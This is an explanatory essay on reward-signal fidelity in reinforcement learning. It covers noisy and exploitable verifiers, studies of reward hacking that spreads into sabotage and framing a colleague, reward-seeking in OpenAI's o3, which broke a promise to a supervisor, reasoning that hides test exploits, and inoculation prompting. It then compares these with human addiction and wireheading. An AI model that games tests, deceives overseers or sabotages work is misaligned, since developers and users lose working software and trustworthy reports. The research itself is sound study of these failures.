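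A self-driving taxi could save its passenger a minute by using a quiet street with 30 residents. If the minute is worth 10 points and the disturbance subtracts 0.5 points per resident, the total is 10 − 15 = −5 and the taxi should take the main road. If the disturbance subtracts only 0.2 points per resident, the total is 10 − 6 = 4 and the taxi should take the quiet street. The engineer can measure the noise and the time saved, but no measurement determines how much a resident's peace should count relative to a passenger's time.

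Knox and colleagues explore using money as the unit for a driving reward. This would at least make different effects comparable, and engineers could look up repair bills and fuel prices. But if the value of quiet is based on what residents would pay for it, a self-driving taxi will tend to drive through poorer streets, where people can afford to pay less.

Learning the reward from human choices doesn't remove this problem either, because pooling people's comparisons can hide strong disagreements and developers decide whom to ask. Even to write their "true" rewards, Pan and colleagues had to decide things like how much political discontent should count against lives saved in an epidemic.

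Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their 15 traits are a starting point and think the choice of values for advanced AI should draw on public deliberation and democratic input. OpenAI similarly says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. For now, Newsroom America reports, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what both allow. People affected by the model's actions, such as a pedestrian or a patient's relative, may not be users, so they depend on how much weight OpenAI, developers and users choose to give them.

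## What happens to an artificial agent when its reward signal is wrong

Even when developers know exactly what they want, their graders make mistakes. A set of unit tests may miss a bug, or a language model that scores essays may give full marks to one with an invented quotation. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior earned the points. What an agent learns therefore depends, though perhaps not entirely, on the fidelity of its reward signal, meaning how closely the signal matches what the developers want to reward.

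An agent trained on an accurate reward can still behave in unintended ways, and a less accurate reward doesn't always produce a worse agent. A model can learn almost as well from a checker that is wrong a fifth of the time as from a perfect one. It can also learn to cheat from a checker that is nearly always right. Much depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the model can learn.

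### Random errors in a pass/fail checker

Suppose a checker gives 1 to every program it passes and 0 to every program it fails. It passes 90 per cent of right programs but also 30 per cent of wrong ones, and its mistakes are random. A right program earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3. The average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is the difference:

J = share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

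Youden's index, J, is the share of correct programs that a checker passes minus the share of incorrect programs that it passes. If half the programs are correct, a checker with a J of 0.6 is wrong a fifth of the time, but correct programs still earn more on average, so training moves the model towards them. A checker that passes 40 per cent of correct programs and 60 per cent of incorrect ones has a J of −0.2, so incorrect programs earn more on average and training moves the model towards those instead. If a checker passes programs at random, J is 0 and the rewards give the model no information about which programs are correct.

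Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how J affects a widely used method for training language models on verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the scores vary. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

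Dividing by σ turns the average gap between right and wrong answers into J/σ. If half the answers are right, σ is 0.5 for a perfect checker, and the gap is 1/0.5 = 2. For the checker with a J of 0.6, σ is 0.49 and the gap is about 1.2. If p is the share of wrong answers and α is the learning rate, the simplest version of the theory gives:

change in p at each step = −α × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Only J can be negative here, so p keeps falling towards 0 when J is positive, even if the checker makes many mistakes, and rises towards 1 when J is negative. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", because as long as J is positive, random errors slow training without changing where it ends.

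Training can be much slower when the checker sometimes fails right answers. Late in training, cutting the model's error rate to a tenth requires about tripling the total number of training steps if the checker never makes this mistake, but multiplying it by ten if it sometimes does. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore have to stop before the model reaches the expected final accuracy.

The formula also implies that the reward has no effect if the model never produces a right answer, because p is then 1 and the change is 0, however good the checker is. What the model learned before reinforcement learning determines which answers the reward can strengthen, so the model's final behavior can't depend entirely on the reward.

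### Two experiments with noisy checkers

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They ran unit tests on each program the model wrote, then changed some of the results at random before using them as rewards. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt. Each result below is an average of five runs:

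| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training with a checker only slightly worse than chance almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. Part of that collapse may have another cause, because answers that exceeded the length limit automatically scored 0, and a failing model may write more of them. The noisier runs with a positive J improved but were still well behind the clean runs when training stopped after 1,410 steps. The experiment therefore supports the predicted change of direction at J = 0 better than it supports the idea that all runs above 0 end in the same place.

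The σ in the formula can explain why the two checkers with a J of 0.3 led to different results. At the start, when about 13 per cent of answers are right, the checker that passes no wrong answers passes only about 4 per cent of all answers. Its scores therefore vary little, with a σ of about 0.19 and a J/σ of about 1.6. The checker that passes most wrong answers has a σ of about 0.44 and a J/σ of about 0.7, so it reinforces right answers less than half as strongly. On hard problems, a checker that is too strict does less damage than one that is too lenient, even when J is the same.

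Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a larger model, Qwen3 8B, and simpler programming problems, 374 for training and 90 for validation. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of 16 answers with a fixed probability. At a noise rate of 20 per cent, an average of eight groups in ten push the model in the right direction and two push it in exactly the opposite direction, so the average push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of what it would be without noise. This equals J, because such a checker passes 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones.

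Without noise, the trained models averaged 0.890 out of 1 on the true tests across two checks late in training. At every tested noise rate up to 20 per cent, the average was within one percentage point of that, and at 30 per cent it was about two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, because the researchers ran each setting only three to six times. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better. Heavier noise clearly lowered the models' best scores, by about 8 points at 40 per cent noise and 30 points at 50 per cent.

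Even at 50 per cent, where J is 0, the best scores averaged 0.60, up from 0.49 before training. The researchers added no noise to the 0.25-point penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

The arrangement of the errors may matter as much as their number. Plesner and colleagues flipped test results at a rate of 10 per cent, and the final score was 0.852 when they flipped each result separately and 0.883 when they flipped whole groups. Separate flips can rank a wrong answer above a right one in the same group, whereas after a whole group is flipped, answers that had the same result still share one. However, the scores come from only two and six runs, respectively.

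In both studies, the added errors were random each time a program was tested, so the same wrong program might pass once and fail the next time. The model therefore could not discover a kind of wrong answer that always passed, as it might with real tests, whose flaws stay the same from one run to the next.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Fifty are right, 47 are wrong in ordinary ways, and three are wrong but happen to exploit a flaw in the tests. The checker passes 45 of the right programs, none of the 47 and all three of the exploits. It passes 90 per cent of right programs and 6 per cent of wrong ones, so J is 0.84, higher than for most of the noisy checkers above.

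An exploit earns 1 on average, and a right answer earns 0.9. At first, training makes both more common at the expense of ordinary failures, so the model seems to be improving. Once the ordinary failures are gone, exploits keep spreading at the expense of right answers. By then every wrong answer is an exploit and the checker passes all of them, so J has fallen to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The developer hasn't changed the checker; J has fallen because the model's wrong answers are now all ones that the checker accepts.

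A grader's accuracy depends on which answers it has to grade, and training changes those answers, so measuring its accuracy before training gives only limited reassurance. Rad and colleagues' theory allows J to change over time, but they kept the error rates fixed in their experiments.

Plesner and colleagues may have observed something like this when they replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the trained model reached a best score of 0.871 on the real tests, compared with 0.900 when the real tests supplied the reward. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, its score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more incorrect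 ones. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judge scored training problems while the scores on the real tests came from validation problems, so the experiment does not establish that the model had learned to exploit the judge.

A well-known early case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to maximize the game's score, which increased when the boat hit targets along the route. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, without finishing the race. The game counted the points correctly, but the error was in using the score as a proxy reward for winning the race.

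Language models also find such loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training games, each with a deliberate flaw. The shortcuts models learned included overstating how sure they were that their answers were correct and appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests. Standard measures of performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, as in the early stage of the example with 100 programs. Some shortcuts carried over to other tasks, but only to a limited extent.

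### Whether cheating spreads

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tests could lead a model to misbehave more widely. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about flaws in some of the coding tasks that Anthropic uses in training, then trained the model on those tasks. Once the model had learned to exploit the flaws, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging work and cooperating with people who had harmful aims.

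Nobody outside Anthropic could check this directly, because the company's models and training tasks are private. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four open models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom). They used difficult programming problems with three known flaws in the tests. In one version, they described the flaws in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the flaws, such as news articles and blog posts.

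When the prompt described the flaws, all four models learned to exploit them under most training settings, despite being told not to. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to exploit the flaws but both GPT-OSS models did not, so the same faulty reward can lead one model to cheat and not another.

Wider misbehaviour was less consistent. One of the most misaligned models scored 12.8 per cent for misalignment overall, but most of that came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague in 65 per cent of cases. On the other three tests it misbehaved in 2.5 to 5.5 per cent of cases. Other models that had learned from the documents scored between 5.7 and 10 per cent overall. The documents about reward hacking also seem to have increased misalignment on their own, since two of the four models became more misaligned from them before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues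 had found no such effect.

Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker result. With only three flaws to exploit, a model can memorise three tricks without learning a general tendency to cheat. Their models were also probably smaller and may have had a less definite persona, so that bad behaviour in one setting had less effect on their behaviour elsewhere. The researchers had also made the scoring stricter, because the original tests sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misaligned. The replication confirms that reward hacking can lead to other misaligned behaviour, but does not show that this usually happens.

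### Acting on what the grader wants

Unlike the CoastRunners agent, a language model can represent what a grader is and form beliefs about what it will reward. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it acts on such beliefs, even against what users or developers want.

Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Its motive is hard to detect because it behaves as the developers wanted.

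Researchers can look for the motive in the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may be misleading. In two comparisons, Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a penalty for drifting from their original behaviour more often wrote as though they were solving a problem honestly, then exploited the tests anyway. The researchers had too few runs to be sure the penalty was the cause.

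Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided relying on the reasoning. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the copies:

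grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the model believes the grader rewards it − rate when the model believes the grader rewards the opposite

The reversal is necessary because a single set of documents could change behaviour for other reasons. A model that reads many documents about graders who like a certain style of code might use that style just because the documents mention it so often, or because it infers that users like it too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model instead has to choose between the grader and someone who wants the opposite.

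In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
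|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain a difference as large as the one between 87 and 9 per cent. The early version's results are harder to interpret, since both sets of documents made it break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task had little effect on how often the late version broke its promise.

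The gap also widened during training when averaged across 14 coding tests, in which the documents concerned harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either group and an invented EU regulation. Training therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

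The researchers tested their measure on models whose motives they had some reason to know. They trained three models to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leaders, and on a set of short Python tasks, each model's gap favoured the party it was trained to flatter. Redwood Research had trained a version of GPT-OSS-120b to hack its rewards. On one style of code, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a similar model based on Kimi K2.5.

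These experiments complicate the claim about fidelity. One copy broke its promise 87 per cent of the time and the other 9 per cent, although the researchers changed only the documents. Neither copy was earning any reward in the test. A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards, and that belief can be wrong even if the real reward signal is perfect.

It also isn't clear how general the result is. The o3 versions all came from one training run, and OpenAI normally adds safety training before it releases a model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a small course project that tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The project found no such effect. So reinforcement learning with automatic checks can make a model more reward-seeking but doesn't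 always do so.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reasoning about the grader is only one of many habits that could raise a model's reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the separate pressures that make some traits become more common than others during training. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

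Spreading training across many environments could favour a general habit of working out what the grader rewards over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the model can practise a trick that works only there 10,000 times. If the developer divides them equally among 100 environments, the model can practise each such trick only 100 times. It can still practise working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000 attempts, because every environment has a grader.

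*Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy model. It sorts a model's attempts into those that involve reward-seeking, with share s, and those that don't:

average reward = s × (average reward with reward-seeking) + (1 − s) × (average reward without it)

Suppose a model earns an average reward of 0.7 when it seeks reward and 0.5 when it doesn't. Training then makes reward-seeking more common. But reward-seeking may not take over, because the model is also getting better at each task without it. If the model's average without reward-seeking reaches 0.7 while reward-seeking is still very rare, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading. In simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the environments had to be for it to take over.

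The results of these simulations depend heavily on the assumptions that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. Varied training should also strengthen skills such as arithmetic and careful planning, which are useful in many environments and don't involve thinking about a grader. Whether it produces a capable and honest model or a capable reward-seeker therefore depends partly on how often the graders reward something else more than good work.

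### An accurate reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong behavior when its reward signal is always correct. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when researchers put the coin elsewhere, it kept running right instead of looking for the coin.

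The reward function contained no mistake. During training, an agent that pursued the coin and an agent that headed for the right-hand end would both have earned full reward on every level. Their average rewards would have been equal, much as those for right and wrong answers are when J is 0, so the reward could not steer training toward one goal over the other. Something else must have determined which goal the agent learned, perhaps that "run right" is easier for a neural network to learn than "find the coin".

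This is goal misgeneralisation, and designers can often reduce it by making training more varied. If the coin's position changes from level to level, an agent can't succeed by always running right. Varied training helps less against reward-seeking, because a model whose goal is good work and one whose goal is a high score behave identically unless the grader rewards something other than good work, in which case the reward-seeking model gets more reward.

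Alexander Turner argued more generally in 2022 that trained agents do not aim for reward. In his view, reward shapes an agent's computations during training, but engineers too often imagine it as a statement of what the agent should want. When a robot receives reward for picking up rubbish, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it. The robot may end up with habits that involve rubbish and no interest in the reward itself.

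Turner's distinction explains the boat and the coin game better than the idea that agents want reward. It also weakens the common inference that an agent must be trying to increase reward because the algorithm that produced it increases reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* presents his view alongside two others, that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake and that they could end up with almost any long-term goal. All three are compatible with high reward in training, so we can't tell from high reward alone which is right.

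The results for o3 count against a strong version of Turner's position, because the late model did respond to what it thought would earn reward, but they don't refute it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model values a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Reward could also have produced the model's habit of thinking about graders. Turner is right that reward-seeking doesn't follow automatically from reinforcement learning, but developers still have to check for it.

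### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that some language models in the Qwen family got better at mathematics even when they were trained with random or wrong rewards. If learning depended entirely on accurate rewards, random rewards should have taught these models nothing.

A random reward has a J of 0, so on average it doesn't favor right answers over wrong ones, and any improvement must come from something else. For example, training might strengthen a method that the model already used often and that happens to lead to right answers. Random rewards can do this because the usual algorithms limit how far each update can change the model, and the limit can affect common and rare answers differently. This would bring out an ability from pretraining without teaching the model anything new.

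The noisy-checker studies are a reason for some caution about calling a reward random. The 50 per cent noise in Plesner and colleagues' experiment seemed to make the reward completely uninformative, yet the model still improved. An obvious explanation is that the noise did not affect the penalty for bad formatting. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the checker passed half of all right answers and half of all wrong ones, and the model gained only 0.6 percentage points. That model also belonged to the Qwen family, although the task was programming instead of mathematics.

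Later researchers disagreed about what the 2025 result meant. Plesner and colleagues cite a March 2026 rebuttal by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, who concluded that noisy data does harm this kind of training. Another group re-examined the gains by studying how the algorithm balances trying new answers against repeating familiar ones. The safest reading is that a gain after training with poor rewards is as much evidence about the model's starting abilities as about the rewards. Developers still have reason to care about accuracy, since a better checker produced better results than a coin toss in both noisy-checker studies.

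### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

An agent's behaviour after training can depend on the wording of its training prompts as well as on its reward. The Anthropic study from November 2025 tested this by changing the prompts while keeping the reward the same. When the prompts described exploiting the tests as acceptable, the model still learned to exploit them, but much less of the wider misbehaviour followed. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

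One explanation is that the meaning of an action affects what a model learns from it. Suppose a prompt forbids exploiting the tests, but the model does so anyway and receives a reward of 1. Training makes the model more likely to exploit tests, and may also make it more likely to disobey. If the prompt permits the exploit, the model can earn the same reward without disobeying. Without that permission, a model may generalise from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", as Golechha and colleagues put it.

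Their own test of inoculation prompting was inconclusive. They trained Olmo-7B under six prompts: some forbade hacking, some allowed or requested it, and one was neutral. The model learned to hack under all six, and soonest when the prompt asked it to. The effect on wider misbehaviour was less clear than in Anthropic's study, and on two of the tests the model misbehaved most when trained with inoculation prompts. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because it had only one run per prompt and there was little wider misbehaviour to prevent.

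Giving a model permission to cheat also leaves the reward faulty, so a developer who wants working software still has a model that has learned to pass tests without writing it. Højmark and colleagues add that such prompts only partly prevent unwanted generalisation. Repairing the tests removes the incentive to cheat, whereas changing the prompt can at best limit what else the model learns from cheating.

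## How people respond when their reward signals mislead them

When a language model learns to exploit a faulty test, its developers can repair the test, load an earlier copy of the model and train it again. Nobody can do this for a person whose reward circuits respond to heroin. Most people cope with misleading rewards anyway, but a few have failed about as badly as the agent that steered its boat in circles in a lagoon instead of finishing the race.

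### A lever connected to the brain

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds used a hand-held button to send short bursts of current into a rat's brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999).

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats control the current to electrodes in their brains. For three hours, pressing a large lever sent a pulse to the rat's electrode, and for another half hour the lever did nothing. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed continually for the pulse alone. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at others the rats avoided it.

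Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats pressed a pedal up to 7,000 times an hour to send electric current into their own brains. Pressing that fast could be a kind of tic, so he also made rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. On the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, their average time fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four. The rats had evidently learned to expect the reward. To get more current, they also crossed a floor that shocked their feet, and they tolerated far more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would accept for food.

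Rats with unlimited access to a lever that stimulates their brain's reward circuitry may press it for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. AI researchers took the word "wireheading" from experiments like these, and use it for an agent that gets reward by taking control of its reward signal.

### People with electrodes

In 1963, a group under the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button that stimulated parts of his brain. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) point out in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* that the published article on the experiment never says he consented. Heath later reported sexual arousal in 54 patients after stimulation of the septal region. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that researchers still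 disagree about whether such stimulation gave pleasure or only a craving for more stimulation.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest human case, a 48-year-old woman whose electrode, implanted to treat pain, unexpectedly produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She continued despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. Several times she begged someone to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back soon after.

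One case is weak evidence about people in general, and many thousands of patients have since lived with brain electrodes without anything like this happening. But this patient plainly knew that the device was harming her, and that knowledge alone was not enough to stop her.

### What drugs do to the learning signal

Addictive drugs mislead the reward system chemically. Cocaine blocks the proteins that clear dopamine away after its release, nicotine excites dopamine neurons directly, and heroin suppresses the cells that normally inhibit them. The learning part of the brain then receives much the same signal as when something unexpectedly good happens, even though none of these drugs supplies energy, water or warmth.

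In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs disrupt temporal difference learning. Normally the prediction error shrinks to zero as a reward becomes expected, but Redish supposed that a drug adds a surge, D, that expectation cannot cancel, so the error after a dose is always at least D. If D is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, each dose adds at least 0.05 to the value of whatever led to it. A hundred doses add at least 5, and the value keeps rising with each further dose.

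If cocaine always produces a prediction error, rats should learn about an added cue even when another cue already predicts the drug. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found ordinary blocking, in which the first cue prevents learning about the added one. The simplest version of the theory therefore appears to be wrong for cocaine.

Robinson and Berridge (2024) defend a different account in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system react more and more strongly to the drug and its cues, and the change can last for years after the person stops. They argue that these people come to want the drug more without liking it more.

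### Wanting without liking

Berridge originally expected dopamine to cause pleasure. He measured pleasure in rats by their facial reactions, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the rats' striatum. The animals never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when someone put sugar solution into their mouths. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without any increase in lip-licking.

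A rat's facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure, so evidence from people matters. Suppressing dopamine lowers how much people say they want rewards, including drugs, but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give sugar and milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness.

People can also want something without knowing it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very weak dose and one that delivered salt water. They said that both were worthless and often insisted that they had pressed the buttons equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

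Rolls thinks that wanting normally follows reward value and that the two diverge mainly when drugs or disease interfere with dopamine. This limit on the theory is reasonable, but the theory still covers addiction. Some Parkinson's patients are another example, because drugs that imitate dopamine can give them new compulsions, most often gambling or sex. *True vignettes* describes a woman who went out to buy a vacuum cleaner, found the machines strangely interesting, and went on to buy three more, one of them for her son.

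Other researchers explain addiction by withdrawal, habit or weakened self-control. Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these can contribute, but argue that neither withdrawal nor habit is the main cause. They point out that people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and that finding money and a dealer every day takes ingenuity that no fixed routine could supply. They are defending their own theory, but both objections seem sound.

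Reward signals mislead nearly every rat with a well-placed electrode, but only a minority of people who try heroin, one of the most addictive drugs. An estimated 25 to 40 per cent of those people become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop without treatment in their thirties or forties.

### Overeating

Food is a harder case because it does serve a need. Sung and Small blame overeating on a poor diet that weakens the gut's signals, not on the pleasure of eating.

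Some of their evidence counts against pleasure as the cause. People with an extreme liking for sweetness tend to have more lean mass but not more fat, and GLP-1 drugs apparently cut food intake without making food less enjoyable. Their evidence for blunting includes a trial in which people of healthy weight ate a daily snack for eight weeks. One group ate a snack high in fat and sugar, and the other ate one with the same calories but less of both. The high-fat, high-sugar group came to like a low-fat test food less, although changes in weight and metabolism did not differ between the groups. In another study, researchers delivered fat through a tube that bypassed the mouth. The striatum responded in people of healthy weight but not in people with obesity, even after they had lost a tenth of their weight.

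The snack trial is good evidence that diet changes preferences. But the change was in how much people liked the food, which also fits the pleasure explanation, because people have more reason to choose rich food if plain food becomes less pleasant. The evidence for a link to the gut comes from animals, in which strengthening the gut's signal restored the taste for low-fat food. The tube study doesn't show whether the weak response came before or after the obesity. Both explanations could be partly right. In reward-model terms, the pleasure explanation is that the quick estimate from taste is too high, and the gut explanation is that the slower check on that estimate has stopped working.

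### The body's own limits

When the slower check does work, it can overrule a pleasant taste. An animal that falls ill after eating something avoids that flavour afterwards.

Hormones also change how rewarding things are from hour to hour. In rodents, insulin and leptin, which signal that the body has enough energy, reduce the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, while ghrelin, which rises during fasting, increases it. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* (Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord, 2025) reviews this evidence and adds that the brain's response to insulin is weak or absent in people with obesity or insulin resistance. In these people, insulin can therefore fail to limit reward.

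Satiety and other bodily states still limited how much some of Olds's rats stimulated their brains, depending on where the current entered. With electrodes in the hypothalamus, one rat pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. With an electrode in the septal area, another pressed about 1,000 times in total whether it had one hour a day or 24. At certain sites and currents, hungry rats pressed more than full ones, and one castrated rat pressed only while receiving testosterone.

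These checks mostly don't apply to drugs. Ghrelin increases the dopamine response to drugs as well as to food, but a dose of cocaine doesn't end hunger the way a meal does. Spoiled food makes a person sick within hours, but the harm from drugs may take months or years to appear, long after the reward has reinforced their use.

### Getting used to things

People also tire of rewards. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave simulated agents a reward with this property:

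reward = w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q) + w₃ (r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from the action, and ρ (rho) is an aspiration level. In a one-step task worth 1, with the first two weights at 1 and the third at 0, the first success gives a total reward of 1 + (1 − 0) = 2. As Q rises to 1, the total falls to 1 + (1 − 1) = 1. If the third weight is also 1 and the aspiration level is 3, the last term subtracts 2 every time.

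The researchers searched for the weights that earned an agent the most task reward over its life. Agents that habituated and compared learned faster and did better than ordinary ones, especially where rewards were rare or kept changing, because disappointment pushed them to try other actions. They were also less happy, if happiness is measured by the reward they received. When their aspirations were too high, or many options were almost equally good, they did badly and stayed dissatisfied.

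Habituation helps a person leave a slot machine that has become boring, but it protects poorly against heroin because a user whose pleasure fades may take more. If Robinson and Berridge are right, the user's wanting keeps growing while the pleasure stays the same or declines.

### Other people

Much of what protects people from bad rewards comes from other people. Parents warn children about drugs the children have never seen, and friends notice changes that a person tries to hide. *True vignettes* advises doctors to ask the friends and families of Parkinson's patients about compulsions, because patients often play them down or don't mention them.

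Rules can weaken a craving as well as prevent someone from acting on it. Robinson and Berridge cite flight attendants who smoke but typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. Presumably the cabin has become a signal that cigarettes are unavailable.

Other people can also cause the problem. Casinos and tobacco companies make money from misleading rewards. In 1972, Heath used pleasurable brain stimulation to try to change a gay man's sexual orientation, an episode that Mind Hacks describes as one of the more distasteful in the history of conversion therapy. The patient's reward signal was working as Heath intended, so the patient needed protection from Heath, who controlled it.

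### Refusing a reward in advance

Many people never try heroin, though they believe it would feel wonderful. *Reward Function Design* explains how a reinforcement learner can do this. A person considering a plan imagines its outcome, and the learned value function evaluates that outcome. If the value is low enough, the person drops the plan. The reward function is not involved at this point, because it responds to the drug only once the person takes it.

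Suppose someone's value function gives +8 to the expected high from a drug and −20 to the thought of becoming like an addicted uncle. The plan to take the drug scores −12, so they refuse. Since they never take it, they never receive the reward of 8 that would correct the estimate, and they can go on refusing for life.

If friends pressured them into taking the drug, the first dose would raise the estimate from −12 to −10, assuming a learning rate of 0.1 and no harm yet, because the error is 8 − (−12) = 20. After nine doses the estimate would be above zero. The real process is much messier, but the arithmetic shows why foresight protects people best before the first dose. After that, the drug itself starts to change the estimate, and cues can trigger wanting whatever the estimate is.

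The −20 probably reflects the person's affection for the uncle, fear of illness and wish for other people's respect, all of which come from other reward signals. A person who refuses heroin is still guided by reward, because they are using what many earlier rewards taught them to reject one that is misleading now.

### Medicines that back up a decision

Some people go further and change what a future reward will be. *Reward Function Design* gives the examples of naltrexone for opioids and disulfiram for alcohol, and describes this as essentially editing one's own reward function to agree with the value function.

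Naltrexone fits that description better because it blocks opioid receptors, so a dose of heroin produces little or no high. It also dulls the part of alcohol's reward that depends on the brain's own opioids. Disulfiram leaves the reward for alcohol unchanged and adds a punishment by making the drinker flush and vomit within minutes of a drink. It relies on the drinker's existing dislike of nausea.

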